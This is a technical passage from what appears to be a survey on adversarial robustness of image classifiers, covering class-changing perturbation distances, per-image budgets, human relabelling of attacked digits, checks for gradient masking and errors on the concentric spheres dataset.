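If the rule is simple enough, a formula gives ε* directly. For a closed outline in the example, the ℓ2 value is the brightness of the dimmest outline pixel minus 0.5. For an open one, it is √(Σ(0.5 − p)²), where the sum covers every outline pixel whose brightness p is below 0.5. A closed outline drawn at brightness 0.6 therefore has an ε* of 0.1, a fifth of the value for a bright one.

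The smallest class-changing move also has a closed form for the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, since the other sphere is always 0.3 away. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, used these spheres to study a classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre with only 490 of its 500 coordinates, yet is almost perfect on ordinary test points. By changing only the ten unused coordinates, they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without altering the classifier's answer. A typical point has to travel about 0.70 to do this, more than twice ε*. The shortest route, straight outwards, mostly changes coordinates that the classifier does use, so its answer changes. A budget above ε* therefore makes invariance errors possible but does not guarantee them.

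Squiggles has no such formula, so Kindermans and Staats searched for the boundary. They measured distance in the latent parameters because the rule does not define a label for an arbitrary grid of pixels. For each curve, the search works as follows.

1. Choose an ℓ2 budget ε from nine values, which start at 0.01875 and double each time up to 4.8.
2. Run PGD on the latent parameters for 100 steps of size ε/25, using a network's gradients to push the curve towards the other class.
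3. Recompute the true label from the new parameters.
4. Take the smallest budget at which the label changed as the estimate of ε*.

The network in step 2 only supplies a direction, and the rule determines whether the curve has crossed the boundary. But a network that misjudges some curves would give poor directions around them. To reduce this risk when testing a network on SineNet curves, Kindermans and Staats searched around those curves with a different network, trained on Taylor curves.

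The result is an upper bound on the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation, because a search that fails at a smaller budget may have missed one that exists. In the Taylor loop from the previous section, lowering a₃ alone from 1 to 2/3 brings the curve to the class boundary at a distance of 0.33. Adjusting a₁, a₃, a₅ and a₇ together reaches the boundary at about 0.26, and changing other coefficients might shorten the distance further. Because the budgets double, a search that found the 0.26 change would report 0.3, and one that found only the 0.33 change would report 0.6.

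About 6 percent of all SineNet test curves lay within 0.01875 of the class boundary, compared with 53 percent of those the network misclassified without any attack. A change of 0.01875, spread evenly over 1,200 latent parameters, moves each by about 0.0005 and hardly affects the picture. More than half of the network's ordinary mistakes were therefore on curves that almost belonged to the other class.

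These distances cannot serve as limits on pixel changes. An attacker who edits pixels can erase a short piece of a curve beside a crossing, but no choice of latent parameters produces a curve with a gap. The smallest pixel change that alters the class may involve such off-manifold images, which only people can label.

### Using the nearest image of another class

Handwritten digits have neither a formula nor a generator, but a dataset of them contains many examples of every class. The distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label is another upper bound on ε*. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this distance in the ℓ∞ norm for several datasets. The closest pair of differently labelled training images was 0.737 apart in MNIST, where the usual perturbation budget is 0.1, and 0.212 apart in CIFAR-10, where it is 0.031.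 They also proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every image correctly and gives the same label under all perturbations up to r. From these results, they argued that robustness and accuracy need not conflict.

But the raw distance can be far too high, because two digits by different writers differ in slant, position and thickness as well as class. Tramèr and colleagues removed much of the excess by aligning the images first. Their ℓ0 method works as follows.

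1. Collect the training images of all other classes, leaving out the 20 percent that are least typical.
2. Rotate them by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, slant them by up to 20 percent and resize them by up to 50 percent. Pick the version closest to the original image.
3. Mark the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 and sort them into clusters.
4. Apply each combination of clusters to the original, and use an image-generating network to score how well each result fits the new class.

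Steps 3 and 4 discard differences that do not affect the class, which halved the number of changed pixels on average. The ℓ∞ attack moved each pixel of the original by at most 0.3 or 0.4 towards an aligned image of a chosen class. For example, it always moved a 1 towards a 7 or a 4.

The researchers made 100 images with each method, and one of them also altered 50 random digits by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the raters agreed on a new label.

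| Perturbation | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated (25 pixels at the median) | 55% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The automated figures may be slightly too high. For the ℓ0 images, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 successes, 34 images that kept their label and 18 without a consensus, which add up to 107 when the total should be 100. An earlier paper on the same study, by Jacobsen and colleagues, reports 48 successes for these images at the 70 percent threshold, and 14 instead of 21 for an ℓ∞ change of 0.3. The higher numbers probably include images that most often got a new label, but in less than 70 percent of answers.

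Even the lower figures show how much the raw distance overstates ε*. Half of 0.737 is about 0.37, so by the theorem, some classifier is accurate on the MNIST images and never changes its answer within 0.3 of them. Yet changes of 0.3 turned some digits into others. The theorem is correct, but it covers only the labels of images in the dataset, and people also recognise digits that lie between those images. CIFAR-10 has the same problem. Half its raw separation is more than three times the usual budget, but raters in Bartoldson and colleagues' study found images that had lost their class within that budget.

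The gap between 37 and 88 percent shows that the aligned method also gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the class. A person with a pixel editor found many class changes at 0.4 where the algorithm found none.

The algorithm's images also need checking. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) asked ten people to label 500 of the images and concluded that the algorithm's own labels were unreliable. Retraining an ordinary network on these images with the algorithm's labels cut its accuracy on normal digits from 99.9 to 7.9 percent, while retraining with the people's labels cut it only to 95.0 percent.

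### What the altered digits did to robust networks

Tramèr and colleagues tested their images on a *certified* network, which has a mathematical proof that its answers cannot change when the image changes by no more than a stated limit. For 87 percent of MNIST test digits, the proof guaranteed the correct label under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 images generated automatically at that limit, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time, but its label matched people's on only 60 percent (63 percent in the paper's detailed results). On the images made by hand, the match was 12 percent. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, and the right answer for these images had changed.

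Other robust networks also did badly. On automated images at 0.4 that people had relabelled, an undefended network matched the new label 51 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a network trained on PGD attacks with a budget of 0.3 and 8 percent for Binary-ABS, another defence. Yet by the usual measure, Binary-ABS has a robust accuracy of 60 percent at 0.4.

The size of this gap is uncertain because it depends on the undefended network chosen for comparison. On the relabelled ℓ0 images, the later paper's undefended network scored 80 percent, but the earlier paper's scored 54 percent, slightly below one of the robust networks. Rauter and colleagues found the same overall pattern with their own networks. On hand-made images from Tramèr and colleagues, agreement with people fell from 80.0 percent for an ordinary network to 57.9 percent after adversarial training (training on attacked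 images).

### How a network can be too robust and still accurate

It may seem odd that a network can ignore changes of class and still score well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial task in which ε* is known exactly. Each input is a list of d + 2 numbers. A fair coin sets z to 1 or −1, and the numbers follow from it:

- x₁ = z/2
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise
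- x₃ to x_{d+2} come from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k

The true label is the sign of x₁. Since x₁ is always 1/2 or −1/2, no ℓ∞ change below 1/2 can alter the label, so ε* = 1/2 for every input.

In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, for example, x₂ matches the class 50.5 percent of the time, barely better than chance. But people tidy the data they collect, which can strengthen accidental links between features and classes. MNIST digits, for instance, are centred and straightened. Tramèr and colleagues represent this tidying by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the class 95.5 percent of the time.

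A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is right about 95 percent of the time. Because x₂ is always 1 or −1, no change of 0.99 can alter the classifier's answer, so its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.99, almost twice ε*, is also about 95 percent. But the same budget lets an attacker reverse x₁, and with it the true label, without changing the classifier's answer. Such an attacker can therefore make the classifier disagree with the true label on every input.

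Relying on the many weak numbers x₃ to x_{d+2} causes the opposite failure, sensitivity errors. Shifting each of them by 2/√d reverses their correlation with the class, and if d is 10,000, this shift is only 0.02, far below ε*. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this weakness to the most accurate possible classifier. That seems too strong, since x₁ alone determines the class and the other numbers add no information. A trained network might still depend on them if x₁ were hard to learn, a variant the paper also suggests.

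MNIST appears to contain features like x₂, such as the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues describe this count as fairly predictive of the digit 8 and resistant to ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, although it presumably has little to do with being an 8 in general. It is the same kind of shortcut as using the pixel sum to identify a closed ring.

### Setting a budget

To rule out a change of class for a single image x, the budget ε must be less than ε*(x). For a whole test set, it must be less than the smallest ε*(x) in the set. In the outline example, with every stroke at full brightness, an ℓ2 budget must not exceed 0.5, because a slightly larger change can open a complete outline.

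An upper bound on ε* can show that a budget is too large, but not that it is safe. If a search finds a class change of size 0.3, a budget of 0.3 is too large, but 0.2 may be too large as well. To show that a budget is safe, researchers need a closed form for ε* or another guaranteed lower bound. Without one, they can recompute the label of every attacked image.

If the classes touch, as they do in Squiggles, no single budget satisfies the rule, because some curves lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. Researchers can then discard the images near the boundary, recompute the labels after each attack, or give each image its own budget.

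Too large a budget does even more harm in training than in testing. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) shows this with a dataset of two points from different classes that lie closer together than the budget. A classifier that labels both correctly has a robust error of 100 percent, because a change within the budget can turn either point into the other. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of only 50 percent. Training that minimises robust error would therefore select the classifier that ignores its input.

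This is a practical concern for photographs too. Tramèr and colleagues note that some CIFAR-10 defences aim to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 32/255, although other researchers had shown that changes of this size can turn one class into another. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the attacks used in training can also produce images that no longer show their labelled class.

Keeping the budget below ε* makes the test fair, but training can still leave the network insensitive to changes that alter the class. When Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, the networks agreed with people about the altered digits less often as the budget rose. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. Learning to ignore small changes seems to have made them ignore some larger ones.

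### A separate budget for each image

Jacobsen and colleagues noticed that some pairs of digits were easier than others to turn into each other, and doubted that one budget could suit a whole dataset. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) makes the same point geometrically: a radius small enough for images near the class boundary is smaller than necessary for those far from it, where more robustness is possible.

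Chowdhury and Urner propose a radius that depends on the data. For an image x with label y, let ρ(x) be the distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The radius is c · ρ(x) for a constant c. If c is at most 1/2, the regions around two differently labelled images cannot overlap. When the images are a distance D apart, neither has a ρ greater than D, so their radii add up to at most D.

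They illustrate the benefit with four points in the plane. On the left, (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1) belong to different classes, and so do (1, 0.9) and (1, 2) on the right. A horizontal boundary at height 1 separates the classes and stays at least 0.1 from every point, the largest margin the left-hand pair allows, but it passes needlessly close to (1, 0.9). With c = 1/2, the points on the left get a radius of 0.1 and those on the right 0.55, which pushes the boundary up to about 1.45 on the right.

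They tested the idea on five two-dimensional shapes. The inputs are points in the plane, not pictures, and the points of each class lie along lines that form waves, circles, boxes and similar figures. They trained small networks on 1,000 points, either alone or with four extra points placed at random around each one. These lay within either a single fixed radius or two thirds of ρ(x). The robust error below is the share of points for which the network mislabelled the point itself or any of ten random points within half of ρ(x). The "best fixed" columns give the lowest error for any fixed radius.

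| Shape | Robust error: no extra points | Best fixed | Per-point | Ordinary error: no extra points | Best fixed | Per-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sines | 28.8% | 16.9% | 14.0% | 10.4% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| S-figure | 35.2% | 4.3% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| NNN | 38.4% | 19.7% | 9.0% | 21.2% | 9.5% | 4.0% |
| Circles | 44.8% | 17.8% | 25.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Boxes | 34.3% | 22.3% | 20.8% | 8.0% | 7.8% | 7.5% |

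The per-point radius had the lowest robust error on every shape except the circles. Chowdhury and Urner write that it also always had the lowest ordinary error, but a fixed radius was slightly better on the S-figure. The gains were clearest on the sines and the NNN figure, while the differences on the S-figure and the boxes were so small that they could be chance. The robust error also favours the per-point method because both use the same per-point distances. In addition, ten random points can easily miss a small region that an attacker would find. The per-point radius does avoid the need to try a series of fixed radii, the best of which ranged from 0.1 to 2 across the shapes.

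*Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2022), a later version of the paper, keeps the proposal and a proof about a method that gives each new point the label of its nearest training point. If the true labels follow a fixed rule, the method still approaches perfect accuracy as the data grow, even with the proposed points added.

The radius ρ(x) can be too large because it depends on which images the dataset contains. Suppose that every open outline in the earlier example has a three-pixel gap and all squares lie in the same place. The nearest open outline to a complete one is then √3, or about 1.73, away, so the radius is half of this, 0.87. But darkening one pixel by slightly more than 0.5 opens the outline. Using a radius of 0.87 would therefore train the network to classify some outlines with a one-pixel gap as closed. Adding pictures with one-pixel gaps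 would reduce the radius to 0.5, the correct value.

Other methods set each image's budget from the network's behaviour. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) uses the network's loss on the unaltered image, and *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) uses how the network's confidence in the image ranks against its confidence in others. Such budgets may improve training, but they do not depend on where the true class changes. A network can be confident about a curve that almost touches itself, and a budget based on that confidence could allow an attack to make the curve cross itself.

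## Attacking the network and judging what the attack changed

Once researchers have a dataset, a labelling rule and a budget, they can follow these steps to attack a network and find out what each attack changed.

1. Attack the pixels. Run PGD on the image itself, keeping every pixel between black and white.
2. Attack the latent parameters. Run PGD on the numbers behind the same image and let the generator redraw it.
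3. Find the true label of both results. The rule recomputes it from the new latent parameters, but after a pixel attack researchers may have to assign it by other means.
4. Sort the images by whether the prediction and the true label changed.
5. Measure how much of each change fell on the features that decide the class.

The pixel and latent budgets have different units. In the Taylor loop described earlier, changing the coefficient a₃ by 0.1 moves each end of the curve by nearly five pixels, while an ℓ2 pixel budget of 0.1 allows hardly any visible change. Researchers therefore have to choose the two budgets separately, and it helps to record how much each latent attack changed the pixels. Kindermans and Staats judged their pixel budgets by eye. They found an ℓ2 attack very hard to spot below 0.15 and rather obvious above 0.30. They concentrated their analysis on 0.15.

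Stutz and colleagues stopped each attack as soon as the network's answer changed. An attack with a fixed number of steps keeps altering the picture after that point, so it is more likely to change the true label as well.

### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a network correctly classifies 1,000 images from a dataset with two classes, and an attack then produces these invented results.

| | True label unchanged | True label changed |
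|---|---|---|
| Prediction unchanged | 500 (correct) | 50 (invariance errors) |
| Prediction changed | 200 (sensitivity errors) | 250 (correct) |

The usual robust accuracy compares each prediction with the original label. It counts as correct the 500 images on which neither the true label nor the prediction changed and the 50 on which only the true label changed, for a total of 550, or 55 percent. Accuracy against the recomputed label counts the same 500 and the 250 on which the prediction changed along with the true label, for a total of 750, or 75 percent.

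The usual score is 20 points lower because it counts 250 correct answers as wrong and 50 wrong answers as correct, a net loss of 200 images. These mistakes can also cancel out. If each cell in the right-hand column held 150 images, both scores would be 65 percent, although the usual score would have misjudged 300 images. The four counts are therefore more informative than either percentage. They also show that the network was wrong on 200 of the 700 images that kept their class (29 percent) and on 50 of the 300 that changed class (17 percent).

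With only two classes, if an attack changes both the true label and the network's prediction, the prediction must match the new label. This doesn't hold with ten classes, where an attack might turn a 3 into a 5 while the network predicts 8. Such images need their own cell, and so do images that no longer show any class.

The two percentages correspond to two of the definitions that Diochnos and colleagues distinguish, "corrupted instance" for the 55 percent and "error region" for the 75 percent. Their error-region risk is stricter than the count above:

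risk = probability over x that some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ O(x′)

By this definition, the network fails on an input if it misclassifies even one image within the budget. The 75 percent figure is an upper limit on the accuracy because it is based only on the last image of each attack. For example, PGD might change the prediction at step 4 and the true label at step 11. The final image then counts as correct, although the network was wrong from step 4 to step 10. If this happened on 100 of the 250 images, the accuracy would fall to 65 percent. Researchers can catch these cases by recomputing the label at every step and keeping the first image on which the prediction and the label disagree.

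The count of 50 invariance errors is probably also too low, because PGD pushes the prediction away from the original label, whereas an invariance error requires the prediction to keep that label. A better search starts from the smallest perturbation that changes the true class, which a formula gives for the square outline, and checks whether the network's prediction changes too.

### Labelling an image the generator could not have drawn

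The Squiggles rule applies to points on a curve, so it usually can't label an image after a pixel attack. Researchers can extend the rule to all pixel grids, use the label of the nearest image the generator can draw, or ask people to label the attacked image.

An extended rule is the quickest, since a program can apply it at every step of an attack. The rule for the square outline already works this way because it uses only the brightness of the 60 outline pixels. But it does not always match what people see. If an attack darkens one pixel of a complete outline from 1 to 0.49, just below the threshold of 0.5, the label changes to "open", although a person would see an unbroken line with one grey pixel. Under the rule, a network that still answers "closed" has made an invariance error, but a person would consider that answer correct. The rule also ignores the background, so a completely white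 picture counts as "closed".

A designer can reduce the mismatch by leaving images between the two classes unlabelled. For instance, the rule could return "closed" if every outline pixel is at least 0.7, "open" if at least one is at most 0.3, and "no class" otherwise. The image with the grey pixel at 0.49 then gets "no class". Further limits on contrast would exclude the white picture. The stricter rule also raises the class-changing distance ε*. Opening a complete outline now takes an ℓ2 change of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and closing a three-pixel gap takes 0.7√3, or about 1.21, instead of 0.87.

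To find the nearest image the generator can draw, a program adjusts the latent parameters z until the drawing is as close as possible to the attacked image x̃:

z̃ = the z that minimises ‖dec(z) − x̃‖₂

Here dec(z) is the picture drawn from z. Stutz and colleagues ran this search for the FONTS letters with 100 steps of gradient descent per image, and found that more steps did not help. They wanted to measure how far attacked images lie from the data manifold, so they kept the letter and typeface fixed. The search nearly always led back to the original picture, but it could not have led to a different letter. Choosing a label this way would have required repeating the search for all ten letters in all 1,000 typefaces. At 100 steps each, that comes to a million drawings per image.

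Even a perfect search can give the wrong label, because the nearest image depends on the norm and on what the generator can draw. Suppose a generator draws only complete squares and squares with a three-pixel gap, and an attack erases one pixel of a complete square. The attacked image is at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the complete square and √2 (about 1.41) from the nearest square with a gap. The method therefore labels it "closed", although the one-pixel gap is visible.

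People can judge any picture, but their answers depend on how the test is designed. Raters should not know the original label, the network's answer or which images an attacker has altered. Unaltered images should be mixed in to show how reliable the raters are. In Tramèr and colleagues' study of handwritten digits, all raters agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90 percent agreed on each of the other two, so their disagreements about altered digits were mostly due to the alterations. Such tests go back at least to *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), for which 349 people recruited online each looked at three original or altered digits. That paper counted an attack as successful only if people still saw the original class.

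Raters also need a "no class" option. Tramèr and colleagues define the true label to cover unrecognisable images, but their paper doesn't describe giving raters this option. Without it, people must pick a class even for a meaningless picture, and the list of options can suggest an answer. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) reports that people could often match strange-looking adversarial images to the network's label, but its authors doubt that people could easily have done so without some idea of the possible labels.

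Forcing raters to choose a class is especially harmful when there are only two. If ten raters guess at random between "open" and "closed", at least seven will agree 34 percent of the time, so a 70 percent agreement threshold would give labels to about a third of meaningless pictures. With 20 raters, it would still label 12 percent of them.

A practical compromise is to apply an extended rule to every image and have people check a sample, including many images close to the rule's thresholds. If people found that 60 of the 250 images in the bottom right cell had kept their original class, those 60 would become sensitivity errors, and the accuracy against the true label would fall from 75 to 69 percent. The usual score would stay at 55 percent because it doesn't use the new labels.

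### Measuring how semantic a change is

If the network changes its answer, the result counts as a sensitivity error in the table of outcomes, whether the attack fills half the gap in an outline or adds random speckle. Three measurements can help tell these two attacks apart.

The latent distance to the class boundary shows whether a network fails mainly on hard images or on easy ones too. Kindermans and Staats plotted the distances of attacked curves that fooled the network beside those of all curves. If the two distributions look alike, the attack works at almost any distance from the boundary. If the successful attacks cluster near the boundary, the network fails mainly on curves that almost belong to the other class.

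This distance describes the original image, not the perturbation. Pure speckle on a curve that almost crosses itself would get a low value, even though the speckle does not touch the near-crossing.

A direct way to measure the perturbation is to calculate how much of it falls on the class-deciding pixels. If δᵢ is the change to pixel i, then

share = (sum of δᵢ² over the class-deciding pixels) / (sum of δᵢ² over all pixels)

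Because the changes are squared, the shares of different regions add up to 100 percent. In the outline example, 60 of the 1,024 pixels decide the class, so evenly spread noise has a share of about 60/1,024, or 6 percent. Filling the gap has a share of 100 percent, and a white dot in the corner has a share of zero. An attack that mixes the two kinds of change, darkening one outline pixel by 0.6 and changing every other pixel by 0.02, has a share of 50 percent. The picture changes class even though half of the squared change is noise.

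The share ignores the size and direction of a change. An invisible change of 0.001 to one outline pixel scores 100 percent. So does brightening a faint outline, even though that moves the picture further from the other class. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every pixel by the full allowance always scores 60/1,024, even if it darkens the outline and brightens everything else. The share is therefore more useful for ℓ2 attacks, which can concentrate the change on a few pixels.

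It also requires a list of the pixels that decide the class, which is harder to make for curves. The pixels around a crossing clearly matter, but a curve without a crossing could gain one in several places. Kindermans and Staats instead displayed the perturbations as pictures and judged by eye whether they were concentrated on a meaningful region.

They also used their generator to split attacks into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. One way to do this is to use the derivatives ∂X/∂z of the pixels with respect to the latent parameters. Each parameter's derivative gives a direction in which the image can move while staying on the manifold. The on-manifold part of a perturbation is the combination of these directions closest to it, and the off-manifold part is the remainder.

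For example, suppose a generator of three-pixel pictures has one parameter, which brightens the first two pixels equally and leaves the third alone. A perturbation of (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) then has an on-manifold part of (0.2, 0.2, 0) and an off-manifold part of (0.1, −0.1, 0.2). Their squared sizes are 0.08 and 0.06, so 57 percent of the squared change is on-manifold. Researchers can then add each part to the original image separately to see which one changes the network's answer.

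The share of random noise expected to be on-manifold depends on the generator. A Taylor curve image has 3,600 pixels but only 14 latent parameters, so the share is at most 14/3,600, or 0.4 percent. SineNet has 1,200 parameters, but they affect the image only through the coordinates of 100 points, so there are at most 200 independent directions and the share is at most 5.6 percent.

Stutz and colleagues give a reason to expect a low on-manifold share from pixel attacks on an accurate network. If the network correctly classifies nearly all images on the manifold, its loss stays close to zero there. Moving along the manifold then barely changes the loss, so the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase, is almost perpendicular to the manifold. The argument fails near a boundary between touching classes, where the loss also has to rise along the manifold.

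The split assumes that the manifold is nearly flat over the length of the perturbation, which is reasonable only for small perturbations. Stutz and colleagues avoided this assumption by measuring the distance from the attacked image to the nearest image the generator can draw. If this distance is about as large as the perturbation, the attack moved almost straight off the manifold.

However, an on-manifold change is not always semantic. For example, sliding a letter sideways keeps it on the manifold without affecting its class. Erasing part of a curve at a crossing could remove the crossing, even though the change is off-manifold. The on-manifold share can therefore differ from the share on class-deciding pixels, so both are worth reporting.

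### Checking that the attack was strong enough

All these measurements depend on the attack finding the network's weaknesses. If the attack is too weak, many of the 500 images on which nothing changed may belong among the sensitivity errors. A weak attack may also succeed only on images close to the class boundary, making the network appear to fail only on hard cases even though a stronger attack would fool it on easy ones too.

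A common cause is gradient masking, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines as a network having gradients that don't help find adversarial examples. For instance, a network might round every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying a picture. A tiny change to a pixel at 0.8 then has no effect, so the gradient for that pixel is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker who tries larger changes can still fool the network. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three kinds of unhelpful gradient: missing or incorrect gradients (as in this example), gradients that vary because the network uses random numbers when classifying, and gradients too small or too large to use.

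Several checks can reveal a weak attack or masked gradients. The last four come from that paper and from *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020).

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Run more steps | Accuracy keeps falling |
| Restart from more random points and keep the worst result | Accuracy keeps falling |
| Compare PGD with a single large gradient step | The single step fools the network more often |
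| Try images made by attacking a different network | They fool the network more often than a direct attack |
| Try an attack that uses no gradients | It fools the network more often than PGD |
| Make the budget very large | Many images keep their original prediction |

The last check can be made exact with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The network can give only one answer for that grey picture, so with two classes of equal size, its true robust accuracy cannot exceed 50 percent. A higher measured accuracy proves that the attack missed perturbations that would have succeeded. The check works only with the original labels. Accuracy against recomputed labels need not fall as the budget grows, because a large change can produce a clear example of the other class. Kindermans and Staats observed this when they attacked latent parameters.

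Using a different kind of attack guards against faults specific to PGD. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, includes modified versions of PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy under their 40-step PGD attack is usually only about 1 percent higher than under AutoAttack, so a much larger gap would be suspicious. Stutz and colleagues repeated their experiments with another gradient attack and with images made by attacking other networks. Both alternatives fooled the networks less often than their main attack but led to the same conclusions.

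Researchers can examine the path of an attack as well as its result. Durgule (2026) did so in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* with a small network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. Durgule trained the network in three ways and measured its accuracy under 20-step ℓ∞ PGD with three restarts.

| Training | Accuracy without an attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
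| With PGD attacks of 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| With PGD attacks of 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded the loss at every step for 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The average loss of the two attack-trained networks rose similarly, ending at 0.388 for one and 0.440 for the other. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a network is, since the accuracies of these two differ by almost 60 points. But that difference is at a budget of 0.2, and the loss curves are for a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies are 73 and 75 percent and one would expect similar curves.

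The results on gradient direction are more informative because they compare the networks at the same budget. Durgule measured how similar the gradients of successive steps were, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Similarity at the first step averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, although the two were almost equally accurate under that attack. An erratic gradient is therefore not enough to show that a network is robust or that an attack has failed.

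Durgule thinks the clearest sign of robustness is the step at which the network first gives a wrong answer. This measure separates the ordinary network, which usually failed after one step, from the other two. Those two are harder to tell apart. The accuracies in the table imply that, after the attack at 0.1, they still correctly classified about 85 and 89 percent of the images they had classified correctly before it.

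The loss levelled off before step 20, which suggests that more steps would have made little difference. But a loss can also level off because the attack is stuck, so this does not rule out masked gradients. Durgule did not vary the number of steps or restarts and left AutoAttack to future work.

A network may mask its gradients even when it shows none of the five typical signs that researchers commonly check for. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents such a case in its study of defences that add random noise inside the network. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes another cause of inflated robustness scores that differs from the usual kinds of masking.

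Shape datasets also let researchers test the attack itself, because they can construct some successful attacks in advance. Filling a three-pixel gap to half brightness is an ℓ2 change of 0.87. If this changes the network's prediction from "open" to "closed", a PGD attack with a budget of 0.87 that fails on the same image has missed a known solution. Passing this test doesn't prove that the attack is strong enough, since an attack that finds every filled gap may still miss smaller, noise-like perturbations that would fool the network.

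## What attacks on ordinarily trained networks look like

Ordinary training uses only images without added noise or adversarial changes. Researchers have found small changes that fool networks trained this way on concentric spheres, centred lines, the FONTS letters and the Squiggles curves. Some of the changed images are ones that the dataset's generator could have produced, and others are not.

### Rare errors on the concentric spheres

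Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million different points, the network correctly classified all 20 million new test points, 10 million from each sphere.

The attack looked for errors on the data manifold. It ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps, rescaling the point after each step so that it returned to its own sphere and kept its true label. From random starting points on the inner sphere, it reached an error after an average distance of only 0.18, well below the class-changing distance of 0.3. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

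The errors appeared only in high dimensions. A network trained on 100 points in two dimensions made no errors on the manifold. Gilmer and colleagues also tried from 10 to 100 dimensions in steps of 10. The attack failed at every step below 100 and succeeded at 100, where it found errors at an average distance of about 0.7. They point out that a failed attack does not prove that a network has no errors.

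To see how a network could be so accurate and still have errors so close by, they trained a simpler one whose class boundary has a formula. After a rotation of the coordinates, this network calculates

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer" if the sum is above 1. The squares themselves add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one, so the network is right everywhere only if each α lies between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1. After training on 50 million points, every α did, and the network had no adversarial examples at all. After training on one million points, 325 of the 500 were outside the range, yet the network again made no mistakes on 20 million test points. The paper estimates its error rate at 10⁻²⁰. (One of its captions instead gives 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹.)

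The wrong coefficients cause few errors on random points because they cancel out. Suppose half of them are 1.2 and half are 0.4. A random point on the inner sphere spreads its squared length almost evenly over the 500 coordinates, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, 0.8, and the network correctly answers "inner". An attacker can shift squared length towards the coordinates with a coefficient of 1.2. Once those coordinates hold three quarters of it, the sum reaches 1 and the answer changes. This takes a move of only 0.26, but the chance that a random point is this uneven is less than one in a trillion.

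Further training does not always repair such errors. Gilmer and colleagues started one network with every coefficient in the correct range, then trained it. Its average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps they could again find errors with the attack. The loss can fall because the network becomes more confident on typical points, even while individual coefficients drift out of range.

### How far away an error can be

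Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this dataset. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate μ of 1 percent it is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the limit is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000.

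The limit comes from the shape of high-dimensional spheres. A classifier's errors are as far as possible from other points when they form a cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point is usually within a few hundredths of zero, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. Even a cap that covers 1 percent of the sphere must therefore extend almost to the equator.

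The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of five sizes. As long as a network still made enough errors to count, the average distance to its nearest error was close to the maximum the geometry allows. An eight-layer network with 29 million weights did about as well as the simple one with the formula. On the spheres, even a small test error implies that there are errors nearby.

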